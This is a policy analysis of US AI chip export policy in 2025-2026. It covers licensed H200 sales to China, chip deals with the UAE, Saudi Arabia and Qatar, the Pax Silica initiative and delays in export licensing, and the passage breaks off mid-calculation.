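The limits are set just above the specifications of the MI325X, which BIS names in the rule as an example alongside the H200. The policy covers only exports from the United States. If Nvidia applied to ship the same H200s directly from Taiwan, it would face a presumption of denial.

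Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US customers. BIS also caps the total processing power shipped to China and Macau at 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to US customers in the same product. Since every H200 has the same processing power, the company can ship at most one to China for every two it ships to US customers.

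When calculating the cap on sales to China, BIS counts American sales from the day the product first shipped. Nvidia began selling the H200 in 2024, so the cap on its first Chinese orders could reflect nearly two years of past sales. The cap will rise slowly from now on if American customers prefer newer chips.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and hold no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. These tests would detect chips more powerful than the exporter declared, but they cannot show who uses the chips after delivery.

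BIS relies on customer checks to control who uses the chips. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. It must also list any intended remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, but American officials generally need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

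One condition could affect what Chinese companies publish. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not named in the application. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from releasing an open-weight model it trained on licensed H200s.

### Approved in Washington, held in Hong Kong

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS authorised shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies under the new policy, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Those figures come from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026, reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the chips were H200s.

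The committee pointed out that the US Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. BIS's regulations define military users separately, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, but they do show that its ban on military users is narrower than it sounds.

Deliveries were far smaller than US approvals. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing also had its own approval process. The Information reported that month that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and they wanted the companies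 to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

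Having 100,000 chips rather than 10,000 makes a large difference to a company that wants to train a leading model. At a third of full speed with 16-bit numbers, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about eleven months on 10,000 H200s and about five weeks on 100,000. Even 10,000 chips are useful for experiments and for training smaller models.

In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also entered through intermediaries (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

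The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October for its Hopper chips, which include the H200. At a plausible price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 each for several companies. The full stockpile would have cost around $18 billion. Given Kessler's testimony in July, it could hardly have arrived before the quarter began. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stockpile as sales by 25 October, some of the chips may have come through other channels, or the estimate may be too high.

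### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before amid reports of an affair with a woman allegedly linked to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, at Trump's urging.

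As of 5 December, there was no report that the shipments had resumed. On 30 November, Nvidia announced new compliance measures under which smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips will have to verify their users' identity and location, according to Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*. Nvidia also said it would apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centres that supply computing power to restricted countries, wherever those data centres are located.

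Members of both parties wanted tighter controls. Reuters' *US legislators criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026) quoted calls for Congress to tighten China's access to advanced chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Much of his statement concerned smuggling and remote access, both of which companies can use whether or not BIS licenses the H200.

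### Huang's case for selling

Huang has made much the same argument for years. He says that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei and others, who will use the money and experience to improve their chips and then compete with Nvidia abroad. Sales to China, he argues, will keep Chinese developers writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and they will have to redo much of that work to switch. In remarks to Congress reported in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang accepted that national security requires some limits on sales, but wrote that within those limits "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win".

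Nvidia has a lot to gain if Huang is right. He put the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025 and told the House in December 2026 that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. His interest in the sales is a reason to check his argument against what Chinese buyers did.

Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* later put Chinese orders for the card at $70 billion, of which Nvidia could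 fill about 1 per cent.

These orders support Huang's claim that Chinese companies would choose Nvidia if they could. But the Chinese government can overrule them, and it seems to be rationing imports according to what Chinese factories cannot yet supply. It let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to keep inference for domestic suppliers. In September its industry ministry asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) described this as a sign that the government might ease its curbs on that card.

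Huang's warning about a protected market for Huawei therefore came partly true even while American sales were legal, because Beijing protected the market itself. For now, Nvidia's absence helps Huawei less than his warning implies, since Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes.

China's dependence on American chips gives Washington influence only if it can credibly threaten to cut off supply, but every cut-off gives buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Chinese companies had seen Washington halt sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allow them again a few months later. The threat is also weaker for chips than for a service, because delivered chips keep working after a ban.

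A more consistent version of the policy would sell China chips while withholding the machines needed to make them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. If those controls hold, Chinese companies will find it harder to replace Nvidia, even if Beijing wants them to.

### The case against

Critics of the sales point to the computing power the licences would have added. The 580,000 H200s that BIS approved by May equal about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. At six stacks per chip, they would also have given China about 3.5 million stacks of scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with the 10 million or more that Chinese firms stockpiled before the 2024 ban. Washington bans the sale of this memory to China as a separate product but licensed its export inside finished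 chips.

By the same measure, the roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia's revenue implies equal about a tenth of Huawei's output. The harm that critics feared was therefore much smaller than one would expect from the approvals, but American policy had little to do with that, because BIS had already agreed to more chips than that.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, objected on military grounds, saying she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. The H200 episode offers little evidence either way about military use, because no public record shows what ByteDance, Tencent or the other buyers did with the chips.

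*US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who call national security an excuse for containing China's development. For a Chinese official who agrees, the anger in Congress is another reason to limit chip imports, since a later law could cancel the licences that the White House grants.

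### Two governments, two vetoes

An H200 chip can lawfully reach a Chinese data centre only if Washington licenses it, Beijing admits it and Nvidia chooses to ship it. In the first half of 2026, Washington allowed sales of up to hundreds of thousands of these chips, but Beijing allowed in almost none. By autumn Beijing had let in tens of thousands, but Nvidia then stopped shipping them.

This makes the controls much better suited to denying China American chips than to making it dependent on them. The US government can refuse a licence without anyone's agreement, although smuggling and rented chips weaken the effect. But selling chips to keep China dependent works only as far as Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them, and Chinese officials have said openly for years that they want independence.

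The same problem reduces what Washington can get in return for the licences. The H200 decision followed trade talks, and the concession is worth less to Beijing if most of it goes unused. It still has some value, because Beijing can buy the chips when its own suppliers fall short. If the reports from Hong Kong are right, Beijing could add several hundred thousand H200s to the mainland's supply by changing its import policy, and Washington would have little time to respond.

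## What does each side give in a data-centre deal?

China kept out most of the chips that the United States offered it. Gulf governments want as many American AI chips as they can get, which gives the United States much more bargaining power with them. Since May 2025 it has made deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

The United States offers permission to buy the chips, along with American cloud companies to run many of the data centres. The partner government promises to invest in the United States, guard the chips, remove or avoid Chinese equipment, and side with Washington on technology policy. Few of these promises appear in a published text, so outsiders have to infer the terms from regulations, press releases and company announcements.

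### The UAE gives up Chinese suppliers

The UAE began making concessions before it had any deal. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, worked with Chinese companies until 2023, notably on AI research, and had ties to Huawei, the genomics company BGI and ByteDance. In December that year its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would cut those ties. Trends MENA quoted him as saying, "We cannot work with both sides." Fortune (2023) reported that one of his reasons was the American lead in advanced chips.

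Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year and took a seat on its board. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its systems to get the investment, according to The Next Web. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* treats the UAE as a test case for how Washington should deal with ambitious states that want good relations with both powers. G42's choice suggests that the prospect of American chips can change a company's behaviour well before any chips arrive. The US government did not authorise large exports to G42 itself until November 2025.

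### The Abu Dhabi campus

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. G42 is developing the campus's central project, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, SoftBank and Nvidia. Nvidia will supply the cluster with GB300 chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes these plans and their Saudi counterparts.

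Developers state the size of a data centre in units of electrical power, while governments approve numbers of chips. A recent Saudi plan gives a rough way to convert one into the other, since it combines about 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts a chip. At that rate:

Stargate UAE: 1 GW ÷ 3.1 kW ≈ 320,000 chips

Whole campus: 5 GW ÷ 3.1 kW ≈ 1.6 million chips

Neither government has officially said how many chips the UAE may buy. American media widely reported that the May 2025 framework allowed 500,000 a year until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. Three years at that rate would come to 1.5 million chips, about enough for the whole campus.

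The first approvals were much smaller and left G42 out. In October 2025 the US government cleared exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investment. G42 argued that it could safely own the chips too, citing "gold-standard" measures against diversion to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. G42's chips would fill about a ninth of Stargate UAE.

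G42 has to run these chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules that it wrote and US officials approved. In February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres. After meeting UAE officials in March, the State Department acknowledged this progress and promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 and its American partners were also considering a "common operating picture", a shared system for monitoring the sites.

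### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. It is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral regimes through which states coordinate export controls. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

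Some press accounts gave the impression that the UAE no longer needed licences. The law firm behind Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected them: BIS had widened access to licence exceptions and kept the underlying requirements. For AI chips, a company in the UAE still needs a licence unless it is on a list of approved recipients, which BIS published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list has three parts:

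- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but a dealer who buys the chips and passes them on need not be. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can object to an ordinary licence application, have no stated role in this decision. BIS also "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list.

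G42 and Core42 have their status only until 6 April 2027, and will have to apply to keep it unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define that phrase. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. A sale would be a much larger concession than removing Huawei equipment, because Abu Dhabi would give up control of its leading AI company.

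The UAE also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In explaining the July rule, BIS cited more than $1 trillion of existing UAE investment and the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. The chips were therefore partly a reward for military cooperation, which makes it difficult to isolate what the UAE gave for them in AI policy.

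In the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, says of his country's alignment with the US, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." But a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, cites concern that allies such as the UAE increasingly work with China on AI. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers applied only to G42, and the published rule does not forbid other Emirati firms from using Chinese technology.

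### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

Saudi Arabia's deal centres on Humain, which said on 19 November 2025, the day of a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000, about 6 per cent of that. Elon Musk had announced during the Saudi visit to Washington that Humain and his company xAI would build a 500-megawatt data centre, which would need around 160,000 chips at the rate used above.

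In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced the plan for 27,000 chips, with the first phase due by the end of the year and large deployments from mid-2027. That number fits within the 2025 authorisation, but the xAI centre and the rest of the 600,000 chips do not. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute as saying that the G42 and Humain deals "sit on government-to-government agreements that were already in place". Those agreements may help Humain get further approvals, but the purchase of 600,000 chips remains a company's plan.

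The US has made a larger commitment to Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agreed on 23 November 2026 to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by US companies. The terms cover physical security, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

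Washington reserves two-thirds of the chips for American operators, which keeps most of the chips with companies it can fine or prosecute at home and brings those companies business. Qatar gets AI services on its own soil but will own at most a third of the computing power under the deal.

The department presented the deal as a continuation of a May 2025 economic partnership with Qatar worth "at least $1.2 trillion", which includes investment in the United States. Qatar's economy produces a little over $200 billion a year, so that is more than five years of its output. The department gave no timetable for the money and did not say whether the chips depend on it.

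The figure for Israel comes from Nvidia, which said on 30 November 2026 that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin chips there by 2030. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) adds this to the Qatari figure, but only the Qatari figure is a government authorisation. Nvidia's figure is a forecast of what its customers will install, and the US government has not promised to approve that many chips.

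### Three kinds of permission

The arrangements differ in how much control BIS keeps over later shipments and how far ahead a buyer can plan:

| | Licence | Capped multi-year agreement | Licence-free status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Humain, November 2025 | Qatar, November 2026 | G42 and Microsoft in the UAE, July 2026 |
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 chips | Up to 300,000 chips | No cap in the rule |
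| Duration | Set in the licence | Through 2028 | Until 6 April 2027 for G42, no end date for Microsoft |
| Published text | None | Press release | Full rule |

A licence gives BIS the most control, because it can review the buyer again and change the conditions with each new order. A buyer building a campus in stages may need several licences and cannot be sure of getting the later ones.

The Qatari agreement gives Qai and its American partners a chip limit they can use for planning. They will presumably still need licences for the shipments, since BIS has not announced an exemption for Qatar. The Commerce Department has not said whether it must grant every application within the limit, or what would happen to the remaining chips if BIS found a breach.

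The limit also counts chips, so the computing power it allows will grow as Nvidia's products improve. If Qatar bought only Blackwell B200s, 300,000 of them would have the processing power of about 680,000 H200s. Faster chips due before the end of 2028 would raise the total. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has repealed, avoided this problem by capping computing power.

Licence-free status lets an exporter ship to Microsoft's data centres in the UAE without asking BIS first. BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year across all kinds of goods, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Exporters must still obey the separate controls on military and other forbidden uses. BIS introduced the status without a public comment period and could withdraw it in the same way.

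Outsiders can read the full legal terms of only one of these arrangements, the July rule, and even there BIS left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. The US government has not published the licences for Humain and G42, the agreement with Qatar, or the tests that G42's security system must pass. Outsiders know that Qatar accepted know-your-customer checks, but not which customers it must turn away. BIS says the requirements are "rigorous", but outsiders cannot check this.

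### The AI exports programme

The Gulf deals are individual bargains with rich governments. For other buyers, the Trump administration has tried to create a more standard offer. An executive order of 23 July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, which asks consortia of companies to put together "full-stack" packages that include chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries.

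The Commerce Department recognises two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium must cover the whole stack, and US officials offer its package to foreign buyers as part of a "menu". An on-demand consortium forms for a particular sale and need only cover what that buyer needs.

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), US officials may promote a chosen package abroad and give its export licence applications priority. They may also refer the consortium behind it to other agencies, such as the Export-Import Bank, a government lender. According to Pillsbury, the bank launched its own AI export initiative in May 2026. The consortium still needs any licence the rules require.

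Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Salesforce, a business software company, was among those chosen, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

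Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, and warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their test is also useful for the Gulf deals. G42 and its American suppliers would have had little reason to install monitoring to US government specifications on their own, so Washington gained something the market would not have supplied. A priority licence review for a Salesforce package does less for American foreign policy if the buyer would have chosen Salesforce anyway.

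### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the diplomatic side of the same policy, is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank.

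The 35 signatories of a separate AI Opportunity Statement commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). For the United States, this alignment goes beyond China, since it also discourages partners from copying European-style rules.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Israel, Qatar and the UAE, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), they agreed on a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, does not list Saudi Arabia among the ten signatories.

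Joining Pax Silica or signing the San Francisco Declaration does not entitle a country to advanced chips. Singapore did both, joining Pax Silica at the start, but BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going there four days after it signed the declaration. Saudi Arabia had received an authorisation without signing the November text. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March that Pax Silica promised trusted partners access to the "full stack" of American technology but had no licensing terms.

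Membership can also weaken a government's support at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. China objects to the whole arrangement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small" circle and accuses them of politicising the supply chain.

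### Computing power moved abroad

The simplest objection to the Gulf deals is that the chips would be more useful to the United States at home. As long as American cloud companies are short of chips, each chip sent to Doha is one fewer for customers in the United States.

The United States is giving up only a modest share of the chip supply so far. The whole Qatari allowance equals about 5 per cent of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone, and Qatar has until the end of 2028 to use it. American companies will operate most of those chips and can use them for customers elsewhere. The Abu Dhabi campus is a more serious case because its 1.6 million chips would take more than a quarter of a year's Nvidia output. The July rule also does not require exporters to serve American customers first, as the policy on H200 sales to China does.

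The same 300,000 B200s are more important relative to China's supply, because their processing power would equal more than three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. It therefore matters a lot whether Chinese companies could obtain or use them.

### Leakage to China

Before 2025 the US government blocked most large exports of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China. G42's past was one reason for this fear. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that, according to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, the company had passed technology to Huawei that China later used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory" and that the Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List.

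The alleged transfer shows why Washington wants monitoring as well as promises. But it came before G42 broke with its Chinese partners, so it is not evidence that G42 would pass on technology today. G42 also has much more to lose now, because if BIS caught it diverting chips, the company could lose the supply for a campus on which Abu Dhabi's AI plans depend.

The physical chips are probably easier to protect, because large clusters sit in a few known buildings and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Smaller orders are at greater risk of being smuggled through the country's busy ports, and the July rule lets unlisted dealers handle chips on their way to approved recipients. Remote access is harder to police, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Abu Dhabi without moving it. The know-your-customer terms are meant to prevent this, but their details are secret.

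Sam Winter-Levy, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the turmoil at Nvidia to make the company give "more attention to compliance" and check more carefully how Gulf customers use its chips. Those checks would help, but they would depend on Nvidia, which profits from every sale.

Supporters of the deals reply that refusing to sell chips is also risky. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley warned in 2024, in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, that an overprotective United States could drive Gulf states to its adversaries' suppliers. This threat is weak for large clusters now, because Huawei would have to take chips from Chinese customers to fill a Gulf campus. It will grow if Chinese production does, so Washington may get better terms now than in a few years.

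### Data centres in a war zone

The forecast physical risk to Gulf data centres materialised in the 2026 conflict with Iran. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure. The research firm Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

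The strikes defeated a safeguard that cloud companies rely on. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline together, so a customer that had copied its systems across two zones could have lost both copies. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reported disruption to banking and payments. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon's warning that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage".

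A 5-gigawatt campus would concentrate far more value in one place. Its owners could keep copies of their models in other countries, but they would need spare chips to resume work there, and few companies have any. Air defences and dispersed sites would reduce the danger, at some expense. The US government evidently considers the risk acceptable. Four months after the strikes, it gave the UAE better access to chips, partly because of the UAE's help in the same war, and in November it agreed to send 300,000 chips to Qatar.

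Seizure is a separate danger, and the drone strikes are not evidence of how likely it is. An enemy that captured a data centre, or a host government that took one over, would get working chips and perhaps the weights of the models stored there. Washington could stop further deliveries, but cancelling a licence would not switch off the chips already there. The UAE, as host, would have a strong reason not to seize a data centre, because American courts and sanctions can reach the trillion dollars of US investment it offered for the chips.

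### What Gulf governments may do with the chips

Security terms that keep chips from China do not stop a Gulf government from using the chips against its own people. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee says that Xiao, before leading G42, ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati tool for spying on its users' movements and conversations. The July rule made all UAE government agencies eligible for AI chips without a licence, and BIS attached no new conditions on domestic surveillance.

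American cloud companies could refuse to serve an abusive agency, but an agency that buys its own chips does not need their services. The argument that Gulf states would otherwise buy from China is also less persuasive for surveillance, because if an American chip makes surveillance cheaper or more effective, it does the same harm even if someone else might have sold one. Washington would have to negotiate limits on such use separately, and the terms it has published include none.

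The Senate report also questions whether the US side is bargaining only in the public interest. It describes business dealings between Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company tied to the Trump family. The allegation comes from the president's political opponents and does not prove that anyone traded chips for private gain. Publishing the security terms would let outsiders judge whether the United States got enough in return.

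## What do delays in approval cost, and who pays?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia announced AI projects with American partners in May 2025, and their leading AI companies then waited six months for permission to buy the chips. American exporters of many other goods also report longer waits than a few years ago. The US government gained security terms or investment from some of the delays, but a short-staffed agency and unsettled policy caused much of the waiting.

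### From announcement to working chips

On 13 May 2025, Nvidia said that Saudi Arabia's Humain would begin with 18,000 GB300 chips and build data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years. The Emirati campus followed on 15 May, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that 200 megawatts of the campus's first cluster, Stargate UAE, were planned for 2026 (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

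The first licences under the UAE deal came in October 2025 and covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions With Major US Approval for Nvidia Chips*. Only American companies received them, although EnterpriseAM noted early reports that G42 would receive a fifth of the UAE's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country under licences from the Biden administration.

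G42 and Humain received their authorisations on 19 November 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said "both companies" could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which might mean a shared total. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), based on the department's emailed statement, gave the figure as 35,000 each, so the two authorisations covered up to 70,000 chips.

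| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Project announced | 15 May 2025 | 13 May 2025 |
| First licences after the announcement | October 2025, for American companies | 19 November 2025, for Humain |
| Up to 35,000 GB300s for the national AI company | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| First chips delivered | Announced 8 May 2026 | Late December 2025 |
| First major site in use | Commissioning from December 2026 | By about September 2026 |

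Humain received its first chips about six weeks after the authorisation, according to The Gulf Entrepreneur's *Saudi AI Giant Grabs NVIDIA’s Fastest Chips*. In the UAE, the wait between authorisation and first delivery was almost six months. Al Otaiba announced the first batch on 8 May 2026 but did not name the company that received it, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

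Delivered chips can't be used until the building that houses them is finished. Humain's cluster was handling work for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce by about September 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. In Abu Dhabi, G42's data-centre company had finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts by early December but was only starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

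Qatar waited longer than either, getting its chip agreement 18 months after it agreed an economic partnership with Washington in May 2025. None of these governments has published when companies applied for licences, so BIS may have had no application to review for part of each wait.

### What BIS's averages leave out

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in calendar year 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the increase in a July 2026 letter, released through the Senate Banking Committee (2026), as a sign that BIS was failing under its current leaders. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, so nearly all of the rise came before President Trump returned to office.

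BIS calculates the average only from applications it has finished, which leaves out the longest waits. Suppose it receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them in 40 days each and leaves ten undecided for a year. The average would be 40 days until BIS decided the last ten, when it would rise to about 73. BIS also points out that its 62-day average is well below the legal limit of 90 days, but the limit applies to each application, and many could exceed it even with an average of 62.

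Industry figures show much longer waits:

| Group | Period | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All finished applications (BIS) | Fiscal 2023 | 38 days on average |
| All finished applications (BIS) | 2024 | 60 days on average |
| All finished applications (BIS) | 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Chip exports to allies (industry association) | First half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| Exporters without China as a main market (CSIS) | Early 2026 | 135 days, median |
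| Exporters with China as a main market (CSIS) | Early 2026 | 210 days, median |

The last two rows come from CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters in early 2026. More than half the companies reported average reviews of over 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, most of them large chip firms that CSIS reached through trade associations, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply, so the survey cannot establish a typical wait. It is still decent evidence that several major exporters wait more than half a year, which is compatible with BIS's average.

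Companies that trade with China report the longest delays. Some of their applications had been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). In the same survey, 56 per cent said comparable applications had taken one to three months before this administration.

A rough calculation gives the size of the backlog. BIS finished about 30,500 applications in 2025. That was roughly 25 per cent fewer than the year before, according to two people quoted in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. Another person said that the number of applications fell by 15 per cent. If BIS had kept pace with new applications in 2024, these figures imply:

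Finished in 2024: 30,500 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 40,700

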